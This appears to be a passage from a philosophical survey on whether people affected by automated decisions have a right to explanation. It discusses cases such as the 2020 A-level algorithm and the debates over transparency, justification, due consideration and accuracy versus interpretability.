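Lazar thinks justification alone is not enough. A good defence of a decision shows that it was the right one, but not how officials reached it or whether they were entitled to make it. He also cares more about having the officials' reasons on the public record, where people can object to them, than about whether everyone could accept those reasons.

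Another weakness of public reason is that acceptable principles often conflict. Nearly everyone accepts that exam grades should mean the same from year to year and that a student's grade should reflect her own work. In Britain in 2020 the government couldn't fully achieve both, and it couldn't have decided which to sacrifice by appealing to principles that all reasonable people share.

### Who gains from transparency

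Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, would leave such choices to politics. She objects that public reason makes citizens passive recipients of justifications that philosophers have approved in advance. She also criticizes the main technical remedies for opacity. She argues that telling people what they should change to get a better result gives the state more power over how they live, and that disclosing how a model works gives power to experts.

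Her argument about disclosure begins with the simpler models that experts build to imitate opaque ones. Experts must judge which features to imitate closely, and someone must then interpret the simpler model for officials and the public. Government departments often don't understand the systems they have bought, so they hire outside developers to do this, sometimes the same firms that built the systems. Those firms have their own interests, and they can choose what to simplify or leave out. A policy meant to make officials answerable thus creates another group of powerful people who are hard to hold to account.

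Pamuk supports this with a case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a predictive score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The county was unusually open, publishing much of its data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations and an ethics study. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting the score. Experts have not settled the matter, and Pamuk says county officials never publicly defended their trade-offs to the families most affected.

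The case supports Pamuk's view of who did the talking, but less clearly her concern about contractors. Some of the sharpest critics were independent academics, and the county's openness made it easier for people like them to check the tool. Pamuk grants that transparency is better than total opacity, but she argues that ordinary citizens can't do much with it unless other institutions keep the experts in check.

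### The A-level algorithm

Pamuk distinguishes five aspects of a decision that someone might have to justify, and uses a British case to explain why she thinks the choice between them matters. In 2020 the UK government cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams that many university places depend on, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The exams regulator developed an algorithm to assign grades instead. The algorithm used each school's past grades, a ranking of the school's current students based on their teachers' predictions, and past exam results.

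A simplified example shows how such a method affects individual students. Suppose 20 students take chemistry at a school where, in a typical year, two get an A, six a B, eight a C and four a D. The two students at the top of the ranking get an A, the next six a B, and so on. The student ranked third gets a B, even if her teachers predicted an A and she would have earned one in the exam. Even the best student in the school's history would get an A rather than the higher grade of A*.

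| Aspect of the decision | What someone would have to justify in the girl's case |
|---|---|
| The individual result | Why a B is the right grade for her |
| The rule or algorithm | Why her rank and her school's past results should determine it |
| The target | Why the system tries to match the grades of earlier years |
| Training and performance | How the developers built the system to hit that target, and how well it does |
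| Effects on society | Why some kinds of school should lose more than others |

Explanatory techniques mostly explain individual results and the decision rule. Pamuk wants governments to concentrate on a system's target, performance and effects on society, and she calls an account of these a system-level justification. It covers the data, algorithm, decision rule, staff and outcomes together. The people who run the system have to give this justification, because software cannot defend their goals for them. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) made a similar proposal earlier in *Transparency as design publicity*. They proposed explaining an algorithm as a product built for a purpose and providing a measure of how far it achieves that purpose.

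The algorithm gave almost 40 percent of A-level students lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk points out that a list of variables and weights would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether the algorithm had found a real pattern or had a flaw. The government's justification was more useful to its critics. Officials had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep average grades close to those of earlier years, so people could trace the losses at state schools to choices by identifiable officials. Students protested, and within days the government let them have the grades their teachers had given them instead. The head of the regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department both resigned.

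It is hard to say how much of this was due to the justification. Students already had a prediction to compare with their result, and thousands of them got bad news on the same morning. Rejected loan applicants usually have no such prediction and don't know of others rejected at the same time. The A-level algorithm also involved no machine learning, as Pamuk notes, which presumably made it easier to connect the officials' aims to the results.

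### Standards set by law or by politics

Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected category. She says that it was legitimate by Lazar's criteria, but that the public still rightly condemned it for favouring private schools.

Her diagnosis relies on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between forensic and agent-centred accountability. Forensic accountability means judging conduct by norms that already exist, as a court does. Agent-centred accountability is what an employee owes an employer, who can decide what to expect of the work. Pamuk thinks forensic accountability is enough when officials merely apply existing law. A machine-learning system does more, because it finds new patterns and so creates new winners and losers, much as a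 change in taxes or benefits would. She concludes that citizens should judge it as they judge a new policy, in legislative hearings, public consultations, the press and street protests. Officials may defend it by appealing to partisan values, and they don't have to persuade everyone.

This reading of Lazar seems too narrow. He asks that officials treat like cases alike and ignore morally irrelevant features, and he does not limit those features to the ones listed in discrimination law. Under the A-level algorithm, two equally able students could get different grades because of how earlier students at their schools had done. Lazar could object to that, and to using other people's results as evidence about a student. But he would first have to show that a school's record is irrelevant to a student's grade, and the government thought it was relevant. Pamuk's point that people settle such questions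 politically would then apply to him too.

Politically chosen standards also have a weakness, which is clearest in another of her cases. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of searching foreign students' social media accounts with an AI tool for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and cancelling the visas of those it identified. The department reportedly cancelled 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence and did not say how it was using the tool.

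Pamuk argues that a list of heavily weighted phrases would settle little here. If verses from the Quran scored highly, people would suspect bias but couldn't be sure without knowing the context. She would ask how the developers defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they trained the system on, which nationalities it affects most, and how many wrongful cancellations the government will accept to avoid missing one sympathiser. The answers would help Americans judge the policy. But the students can't vote, and a government might persuade its supporters by defending the policy in openly partisan terms. Pamuk treats political accountability as a supplement to lawsuits over rights, and people who can't vote especially need those lawsuits.

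### The individual with a wrong result

The same gap affects citizens when a system is justified overall but wrong about one of them. Washington's officials could have offered a respectable public defence of IMPACT, and Sarah Wysocki would still have lost her job over a forecast she disputed. If officials publish an error rate, citizens know roughly how many mistakes to expect, but a dismissed teacher doesn't know whether her own case is one of them.

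Lazar has more to offer Wysocki than Pamuk does. His account of legitimacy includes due process, so a person facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and defend themselves. Pamuk deliberately moves away from individual explanations and would leave Wysocki to the courts or an ordinary appeal. But appeals need reasons too, and Wysocki's panel had refused to consider hers. Pamuk's approach does address a problem that individual explanations miss. The girl ranked third in chemistry could have fully understood her own B without learning that students at large state schools had done worst.

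### Banks, employers and platforms

Most of these arguments concern the state, and they apply unevenly to private firms. Lazar thinks technology companies plainly govern. For example, states have made platforms enforce copyright law, and the platforms, wanting to avoid liability, predictably remove more than the law requires. He thinks users don't authorise this by agreeing to the terms of service, because the data they share can reveal things about people who never agreed, and because living without digital services is too hard to be a reasonable alternative.

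It is less clear whether lenders and employers govern in Lazar's sense. A bank settles and enforces norms about who may borrow from it, so on a broad reading of his definition it governs, and its lending policy would need democratic authorisation. That seems too demanding for a small bank with many competitors. On a narrower reading, only firms that set terms for a whole area of life would govern, which would exclude most lenders and employers. The narrower reading fits better with Lazar's concern about concentrated power. It might cover a company whose screening product thousands of landlords use, such as the one that reported a disqualifying record for Mikhail Arroyo, but not the individual landlords.

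Binns includes private firms more readily, since his main example is a bank. He expects governments to meet stricter standards but notes that companies also often have to defend their conduct on publicly acceptable grounds. He allows exceptions, noting that nobody minds when a dating site sorts people by sex. Pamuk writes about governments, and her argument depends on a system operating in the name of citizens. A bank's system doesn't operate in its customers' name, though they could still ask legislators to justify the rules under which banks use automated scoring. Vredenburgh's argument applies to the bank more directly, because it depends on people being unable to do without credit, whether or not the bank governs them.

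## Objections to a right to explanation

Some philosophers doubt that people have any right to an explanation when a bank refuses them a loan. One objection is that applicants can get what they need without an explanation. Another is that automated systems cannot provide the kind of explanation applicants want. A third is that human loan officers were never transparent either, so it is unfair to demand transparency from machines.

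### Whether anyone needs the explanation

Doubts about the right's usefulness go back to the early legal debate. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, called it "probably not the remedy you are looking for" and suggested that the uproar over biased algorithms had made any remedy look attractive.

Karlan and Kugelberg argue on philosophical grounds that a right to explanation is, in most cases, superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right grounded in public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system.

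Each complaint fits some cases. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light, who needs only a description of what the camera recorded. In Robodebt, a recipient who still had her payslips could disprove a false debt without knowing how the department had calculated it. A lender may be unable to satisfy the right if its neural network has found a pattern that nobody can put into words, let alone defend by principles that everyone could accept. If the aim is to find out whether a hiring tool rejects too many women, a table of its results by sex will probably be more useful than an account of its design.

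Karlan and Kugelberg also object to singling out algorithms. Governments base many policies on social and natural science that few citizens can follow. Karlan and Kugelberg think defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy, without a good reason for the difference. For example, a health ministry might use an epidemiological model to decide which age groups to vaccinate first. It would publish the order and some reasons for it, but few people would say that a fifty-year-old has a right to an explanation of the model.

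This comparison is most convincing for whole systems. Pamuk could accept it there, because she wants citizens to judge an automated system as they would any other policy. It is less convincing for decisions about individuals. The ministry's model uses facts about the population, which specialists can check without the fifty-year-old's help. Sarah Wysocki's score depended on the earlier results of particular children, and she was best placed to notice that those results looked wrong. Telling people which facts counted can reveal mistakes when they know those facts better than the decision-maker does.

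Another reply appeals to a right to contest decisions. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), some scholars derive the right to explanation from this right because they think nobody can exercise it without an explanation. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Stefan Buijsman makes the narrower claim that people can often challenge the data behind a decision, or the system's general performance, if they have access to the data and the performance figures, but need to know the system's reasoning to dispute it. A person may want to do so even if she accepts all the facts.

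Buijsman considers a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer that seems to avoid this problem. The person affected by the decision suggests a different boundary between acceptance and refusal, and someone tests it against the system's boundary. He answers that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's boundary lies, so it is hard to say how the alternative differs. He adds that a person's getting the result they want from an alternative boundary is no argument for adopting it.

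Karlan and Kugelberg argue that the cases in which only an explanation would suffice are too rare to support a right. These cases are hard to count, because an unexplained mistake looks much like an unexplained correct decision. Rarity may also be the wrong test. Many defendants would get the same verdict without a lawyer, but we don't limit lawyers to the defendants who need them, because nobody can identify those people in advance. The argument from lawyers works only if the safeguard is not too burdensome, so it supports a duty to give short reasons better than a duty to reconstruct what happened inside a neural network.

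Rubel and colleagues take a middle position. They defend a defeasible claim to information about algorithmic systems, one that strong enough opposing considerations can outweigh. Such a claim needs less support than a right does, so it matters less that the decisive cases are rare.

In *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh argues that explanations of algorithms in the workplace and the labour market are valuable in themselves as well as for what people can do with them. People need to understand the institutions at the centre of their lives in order to reflect on their relationship to them. If she is right, an employee who can't make sense of her workplace loses something even if she can't change it, and the objection that explanations are a poor means to some other end doesn't address that loss. But this value is hard to weigh against the cost of providing explanations, and it supports explaining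 how an institution works more than explaining a single refusal.

### Due consideration

David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl think decision-makers owe people due consideration rather than an explanation. This duty is partly epistemic and partly practical. Roughly, decision-makers have to learn what is relevant to a person's case and then take it into account in the decision.

An explanation doesn't guarantee that a person's case was properly considered. The panel that rejected Wysocki's appeal told her why, but it had not considered her evidence. A committee can also study an application carefully and then send a one-line rejection. The applicant might like to know more, but the committee did consider her application.

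Grant and colleagues think that using opaque systems for high-stakes decisions can violate the duty of consideration, and that this weighs heavily against using them. For example, the manager who turned Mikhail Arroyo down relied on a report of a disqualifying record without knowing what the record was. However kind or careful he may have been otherwise, he couldn't give proper weight to a fact he didn't have. On this account, the decision-maker is the person who most needs to understand the system.

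Vredenburgh could accept this duty and still say that it isn't enough. Decision-subjects have to be able to tell whether they received due consideration, and a statement of reasons is often the only evidence they see. Arroyo's mother discovered the manager's failure because she asked him for a reason and he had none. Wysocki learned from the panel's explanation that it had ignored her evidence. An explanation makes a lack of consideration easier to notice and prove, though it can't replace consideration.

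### Reasons that a model may not have

Even if decision-subjects need explanations, automated systems may not be able to supply them. Taylor approaches this problem by asking what people want explanations for, and answers that they want transparency so they can check decisions for fairness, protect their own autonomy, and judge whether a system is likely to harm society.

Taylor makes two modest assumptions to avoid relying on a full theory of explanation. The first is that an explanation has to suit the context in which someone asks for it. The second is that we can at least partly explain an event by identifying a difference-maker, a factor without which the event would not have happened. For example, if a window would not have broken without someone throwing a rock, the throw helps to explain why it broke.

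Some difference-makers are more useful than others. A mortgage applicant who learns that she was refused because she lacked a long loan history knows what to change, but not whether the refusal was fair. A long loan history may count because it independently shows that someone uses credit responsibly, or only because it correlates with affluence. In Taylor's other example, a YouTube viewer is recommended a conspiracy video because it resembles videos he has already watched. That explanation seems less harmless once he learns that similarity counted because people who watch such videos are more likely to binge.

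In both examples, the person needs to know why the factor made a difference. Taylor thinks this sometimes calls for a reason explanation, which gives an agent's motivating reasons, and she sees several difficulties in getting one:

- It is not clear that anyone can reliably find the difference-makers in a complex model. Requiring only that an explanation exist in principle would not help, because actual people need to use it.
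- It may not even make sense to ask a machine for its reasons. Taylor compares it to asking a cloud why it rained on you.
- Institutions would have to accept far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers or actuaries, which makes it harder to show that the right is worth its cost.

The difficulty of finding out which factors affected a decision seems less serious than that of finding out whether they were good reasons for it. *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2*, a 2024 Cardiff University blog post, argues that complexity doesn't automatically rule out meaningful explanations of life-changing decisions. Anyone who can run the model can change an applicant's loan history, leave everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, loan history mattered, but the test doesn't show whether there was a good reason for it to matter.

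Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that current explanatory methods can't provide reason explanations, whichever of the two main families of views about such explanations is correct. On the causal or dispositional views, a reason explanation identifies states of the agent that led to the action. Those states must involve the agent treating something as counting in favour of the action, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could involve this.

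On the interpretative views, a reason explanation makes a decision look sensible from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to say, if asked, why a consideration mattered, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. A loan officer who says that an applicant's loan history is too short can usually explain why a lender should care. A list of the inputs that affected a model's score doesn't explain why those inputs should matter to a lender, and attributing concerns to the model would be a guess.

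Graff disagrees with the idea, defended by John Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues, that explainable AI can show a model's reasons. Graff would rather treat the outputs of explainable AI as causal explanations, and warns that people who think they are hearing a model's reasons may expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily. *An Uninterpretable Right* expresses a related worry among some lawyers, arguing that legal rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading because machine reasoning differs so deeply from legal reasoning.

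### Whether rule-level explanations escape

Much of this does not affect Vredenburgh's proposal, because she wants the decision-maker, rather than the machine, to state the rule and explain why it is appropriate. A bank's directors can do this, since they chose to use the model and can say why they think loan history is a fair thing to consider.

Taylor says that an automated system might have reasons by proxy if it reflects those of the company that uses it, but that companies often keep their reasons opaque too. This is a weak reply to someone who thinks companies should have a duty to disclose their reasons, because if secrecy is the only obstacle, a right to explanation would remove it.

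The objection is stronger when the company has no reason beyond the model's record of successful predictions. Suppose a lender's model has learned by itself to favour people with long loan histories. The lender knows that the pattern predicts repayment, but not whether it picks out careful borrowers or rich ones. It could find out by studying its borrowers, and Vredenburgh wants lenders to supply this sort of generalisation about a population. But if the model combines 500 inputs in complicated ways, the lender may be unable even to state the rule it would have to study. Vredenburgh would then fall back on a simpler model that imitates the complex one, which risks giving some people explanations that don't fit their cases.

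Knowing the rule will not reveal every individual mistake either. It was enough in Robodebt, but not for Wysocki, who doubted the data.

Rule-level explanations avoid the puzzle about machines' reasons only if the people in charge can state the rule a system follows and have some idea why it works. They can usually do this when they set the criteria themselves, but it is harder when they used machine learning to select the criteria.

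### Judging systems by their outcomes

Taylor proposes examining the effects of automated decisions instead of looking for the reasons behind them. If a system consistently favours the rich, promotes racist judicial policies or hampers social mobility, people can object to it without knowing how it works. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which defines it by what women face rather than what misogynists feel. On that account, people can object to what a man does without knowing what he feels.

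Under this approach, inspectors can count refusals even if a company keeps its code secret, and a company can't excuse a bad pattern by showing that it meant well. Taylor also thinks the approach can adapt to circumstances. If a secretive company opened up, people could reasonably start asking it for reasons again. If the algorithm itself is opaque, outcomes may be all that people can judge.

However, outcomes don't always show what is wrong. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a flu outbreak in which a health service decides to treat the sickest patients first. It then discovers that a Black patient is four times as likely as a White patient to be refused treatment. White patients may be sicker on average, which would leave the rule as defensible as before. Or the service may be failing to recognise illness in Black patients, which could undermine the rule.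 The service can't tell which from the refusal figures alone, so it has a reason to look for an explanation.

The same problem affects Taylor's mortgage example. A lender that values loan history as a sign of responsibility and a lender that values it as a sign of wealth might refuse exactly the same people. She thinks the second basis is arguably less fair, but the refusals alone would not show which basis a lender used. She could reply that a result that entrenches inequality is bad in either case. That is plausible, but it gives up the distinction that led her to ask for reasons.

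Information about outcomes helps the individual applicant least. Learning that a bank refuses 30 percent of people like her doesn't tell her what to change or whether the bank made a mistake. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness, autonomy and the other aims, and leaves that question to a more developed proposal. For now, Taylor's alternative works better for regulators and campaigners than for a person who wants to contest one decision.

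### A right to justification

Babic and colleagues would replace explanation with justification. Like Vredenburgh, they distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease, so he donates blood to have it tested. His motive fully explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

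Some critics argue that post-hoc explanation methods are meant to provide motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to a decision, but ordinarily fail to do so. People can give normative reasons, which justify a decision, even when nobody can see inside the model. These critics recommend interpretable models for critical decisions but doubt that developers can use them for everything.

Their main analogy is with American appeals courts. An appeals judge usually accepts the facts found at trial and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. She doesn't try to discover what motivated the trial judge, who may not fully know either. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may be too sympathetic to the police, but the appeal depends on the quality of the stated reasons.

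Babic and colleagues use a queue for kidney transplants as their example of an automated decision. Tom learns that an algorithm has placed him low in the queue, and he wants to know why. They think the answer should give moral considerations, such as how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long he and the other patients can expect to live afterwards. Some factors, such as race, might be ruled out whatever the consequences.

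They then test this with an extreme case. Fifty White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, occupy the first fifty places. Fifty healthier Black patients in their twenties occupy the rest, including Tom in position 57. His place seems hard to justify. A defender might say that the order was set by coin tosses, which treat everyone alike. Babic and colleagues think a random procedure might be acceptable for distributing scarce vaccines in an emergency, but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances. They don't decide in general whether a justification should appeal to the procedure, the outcomes or both.

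Some critics conclude that decision-subjects have a right to a justification, not an explanation. A simple algorithm that allocated organs fairly, except that it penalised patients who drove red sports cars, would be easy to explain, but nobody should trust it. These critics also insist that people, not software, must supply the justification, because the data used to train a model can't settle which moral principles should take priority.

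Vredenburgh already asks for something similar, since a normative explanation includes the case for the rule. The main difference is that she also wants people to know the rule the decision-maker actually applied. Suppose an algorithm gave Tom a low place on a transplant list because of his postcode, and doctors later found that a transplant was unlikely to help him. They could justify his place, but their reason would not be the reason he got it. The next patient from his postcode might be an excellent candidate and get the same low place. An adequate justification of the whole system would have to rule this out, which requires finding out whether postcodes affect the results.

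The analogy with appeals courts supports Vredenburgh on this point. An appeals judge can review a decision without knowing what the trial judge was thinking because the trial judge had to find facts and give reasons for the record. A model that outputs only a position in a queue leaves no such record. If hospital staff write the reasons afterwards, they are defending the decision rather than reporting how anyone reached it. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe, so even in their example the real cause of a decision sometimes matters.

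There is also evidence that a justification can satisfy people too easily. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) describes a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments. Participants regarded explanations of an algorithm's purpose as fair, even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. A company that had to justify only its goals could therefore reassure its customers without treating them more fairly.

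### The opacity of human decisions

Defenders of the right often contrast machines with people, who can explain their decisions. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues think this overestimates how well people can explain themselves. Decisions about loans or parole often depend on hunches and first impressions. One researcher they quote says that a well-dressed young applicant is more likely to get a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one. The checker may sincerely cite the applicant's finances, because people are often wrong about their own motives and are good at inventing reasons afterwards.

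Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to explanation, but they object to asking more of machines than we ask of people. When people explain an important decision, even one that took months, they usually name the decisive factor and defend it in a few sentences. Judges and officials give longer reasons, but these are of the same practical kind, and nobody asks for an account of what happened in a judge's brain.

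Proposals for regulating AI have often asked for technical transparency. In 2018 a House of Lords committee conceded that full transparency might be impossible for some systems, but called it imperative in certain safety-critical areas. It wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems there, even if they were less powerful and accurate. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard, and fear that such a requirement would keep the best systems out of the fields that could gain most from them.

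Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They argue that automated systems should be more transparent than human beings in certain kinds of situation, for example in automated transport.

It might be reasonable to expect fuller explanations from software than from people, because people already know a lot about how other people think and where they go wrong. *Accuracy is not all you need!* describes an incident in which Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. If a human driver brakes and says she saw an orange light, her passengers have a fair idea of what she could have mistaken for one, because their eyes and brains work much like hers. They would learn much less from a software message that read "orange light detected".

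Human reasons are useful even when they are incomplete. Buijsman argues that people can judge one another's explanations even though nobody explains themselves perfectly, and that the practice probably arose because it improves decisions. Listeners can also question the reasons they are given. A loan officer who says two years' employment is enough can expect a complaint if she refuses the next applicant with the same record. A machine's output doesn't commit anyone in this way unless an official adopts the reason as their own.

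Machines are easier to test than people. A researcher can run a credit model a thousand times and change only the applicant's postcode, whereas a loan officer would soon notice the test. This weakens the claim that machines are always more opaque than people. It also makes it fairer to demand more information about machines' decisions, because that information is easier to obtain. A mistake in a widely used model can also affect far more people than one officer's prejudice.

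### The same right against people and machines

Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen reject the idea that automated decisions create a special right to explanation. They argue that no decision is purely automated, because people choose the training data and the thresholds, and someone decides to rely on the result. They also deny that human decisions are better just because humans make them. Suppose an overworked doctor phones to say you have a heart problem and need surgery, then hangs up without explaining. You have as much reason to complain as you would if a machine had sent the same message.

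Jongepier and Keymolen base the right on deliberative agency, the ability to make judgements and plans for one's own reasons. A patient who has to choose between surgery and a second opinion can't deliberate properly if she doesn't know why the doctor recommends surgery. They compare this to being deceived, using an example from Kant in which a man borrows money and promises to repay it, though he doesn't intend to. The lender agrees to a loan but actually gives his money away. Jongepier and Keymolen think that withholding an explanation can similarly leave a person unable to choose what she is doing.

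The right applies when the missing knowledge matters to a person's important beliefs or goals, and when another person or institution is responsible for providing it. It is a right to know what a decision was for, so a technical account of how the decision came about would not satisfy it. Jongepier and Keymolen say the right lets people summon the human behind the machine. They can therefore answer the objection that machines have no reasons, since for now they expect people to give the explanation.

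The grounds offered for a right to explanation are broad. Jongepier and Keymolen write that we have a right to know why a friend or partner is late, which would make much ordinary courtesy a matter of rights. Vredenburgh avoids this by applying the right only to powerful and unavoidable institutions, but she agrees with them that it doesn't depend on who or what makes the decision. If human decisions are opaque too, that is a reason to demand better explanations from people as well as machines.

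This is compatible with part of what Günther and Kasirzadeh say. The same right can require different amounts of information in different cases. A patient may understand a doctor who says that a shadow on the scan looks like a tumour. If the finding came from software, the same right may also require telling her whether the software was tested on people like her and whether a doctor checked the image.

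Zerilli and colleagues could accept this as long as the extra information didn't require a worse system. They mainly object to rules that would sacrifice accuracy to make systems easier to inspect, and a right that applies equally to people and machines doesn't resolve that objection. A radiologist who finds more tumours than her colleagues would probably keep her job even if she couldn't explain how she does it.

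## Whether an accurate system needs to be explained

If tests show that a system finds tumours, some philosophers think a hospital may use it even though nobody can explain its outputs. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. On the rival Explanation View, a clinician can justifiably use an output only if she has an explanation of why the system produced it. The debate mostly concerns medicine, but lenders and employers also have to decide whether accuracy is enough.

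### The case for reliability

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) adds the example of citrus fruit, which probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why. London also warns that doctors have harmed patients with treatments based on plausible theories, and he thinks trials are a better guide. Where doctors know little about the underlying causes, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed.

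Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that a doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it, for instance because trials showed it helps people with the same symptoms. A diagnostic system does part of the doctor's reasoning, so it should be compared with the doctor rather than the aspirin. Véliz and others, whom Pierce and colleagues cite, add that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

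Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma base the case for reliability on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. A person with good eyesight can know there is a cup on the table without knowing any optics. Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism applies this theory to software. A doctor may believe a system's recommended chemotherapy dose if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time.

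According to *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reliability in this sense depends not only on a system's test score but also on how people specified, coded and maintained it, and on whether experts think its inputs could indicate what it predicts. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it did well on a test.

A test score also means little until someone says exactly what the system predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite models that warn of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. A review found 44 definitions of the condition in such models. Most of the models claimed to follow the same international standard, but most versions of it left out urine output, its most informative criterion. A doctor who knows that one of these models is accurate may still not know which patients it counts as ill. When the prediction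 is clearly defined, Pierce and colleagues agree that accuracy is usually enough for treating today's patient. They think the best reason to seek causal explanations is to improve care for future patients.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanatory software could make an opaque system transparent. If a second program explains the first, we need a reason to believe the second, and adding a third program would leave us with the same problem. Buijsman answers that explanatory programs are often simple enough to understand, and that some correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. People can also check some explanations directly by changing an input and running the model again.

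Maya Krishnan asks what people want interpretability for, and argues that they can usually achieve those goals in other ways. She thinks a system's reliability may be enough to justify believing its output, and that people can look for discrimination mainly in its results and training data. A doctor may also want to combine the output with her own judgement, and Krishnan thinks it then helps to know which features the doctor and the system each used. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because of a patient's cough and fever, and a system detects it in an X-ray. Their agreement should make her more confident, because they relied on different evidence. If both had used the X-ray, agreement would add less.

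Buijsman points out that if a doctor and a system have used the same features and reached opposite conclusions, a list of those features doesn't show which conclusion to believe. If a colleague disagreed with her, the doctor would ask for reasons. Krishnan accepts that interpretability can be useful, and that scientists looking for causes may need it, but she regards it as one tool among many.

Patients may also need explanations to choose between treatments. Holm discusses an imaginary system that ranks treatments for breast cancer and recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. A clinician who knows only that the system is usually right can't tell the patient why this operation is likely to work better than others, so the patient can't properly weigh it against what she cares about. Holm concludes that validation may be enough to justify some medical decisions, but not those that doctors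 and patients should make together.

### Robbins's catch

Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that only decisions that could do harm need to be explained, whoever or whatever makes them. Nobody needs a justification for the moves of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program. Robbins would also judge some medical systems by their accuracy alone. One example is software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 percent accurate, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He says the software can't cause harm, because the operator would have missed the same cases without it. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume that nobody is having a heart attack unless the software warns them.

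Refusing a loan can do harm, so Robbins thinks lenders have to explain refusals. Someone at the lender must then be able to tell good reasons from bad ones. An official should overrule the refusal if the system's explanation mentions the applicant's height, but can let it stand if the explanation mentions a high ratio of debt to savings. The lender can use the explanation to check the decision only if it already knows which considerations are acceptable. But then it could write them into an ordinary program with readable rules, so it wouldn't need machine learning.

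Robbins admits that an unexpected explanation might teach people something. A diagnostic system might use a particular eye colour as a sign of disease, and researchers could test whether it is one. If it is, he says, programmers can add it to the written rules.

Buijsman thinks Robbins's argument fails because people can often recognise a good reason without being able to write down a complete rule. Most people can tell whether someone drives well, but nobody has managed to turn that knowledge into a full set of instructions. Another reply is that a bank's directors may know that income, debts and repayment history are fair to consider without knowing how much each should count. Machine learning can work out the weights from past loans and produce a short scorecard that anyone can read. Robbins's argument therefore counts against opaque models more than against machine learning, and its strength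 depends on whether readable models are accurate enough.

### Whether simpler models are less accurate

Robbins takes it as widely acknowledged that developers must trade explainability against performance. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends interpretable models, which are simple enough to follow directly. She says that post-hoc explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" because they misdescribe how the model reaches its output. If an explanation matched the model in every case, a lender could decide with the explanation alone and discard the model. Rudin also argues that many different models often fit the same records about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

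Holm reports the reply to the first point that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, but helps people understand how real gases behave. This is a fair defence of simplified explanations in general, but a rejected applicant, unlike an engineer using the gas law, doesn't know even roughly when her explanation stops being accurate.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* reports that four studies from 2020 to 2022, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection, found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. This doesn't show that a simple model will always be as accurate as a complex one. Rudin's argument is most plausible when the data already consist of meaningful facts, such as income and missed payments. It is less plausible for the raw pixels of an X-ray, from which a short scorecard can predict little.

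A lender can measure the difference in accuracy by testing both kinds of model on its own past loans. Suppose a complex model correctly classifies 91 percent of 10,000 applicants and a scorecard correctly classifies 90 percent. Using the scorecard would cause 100 more mistakes, and Cordasco and Véliz's objection to a right to explanation would apply. If the two models do equally well, the lender can't justify choosing the opaque one on grounds of accuracy.

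### Accurate systems and the people who use them

Buijsman argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that even if an opaque model is more accurate, people who care only about outcomes should often still want explanations. Accuracy describes the model's output, but patients and applicants are affected by the final decision, which in high-stakes settings a person usually makes after seeing that output. That person may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

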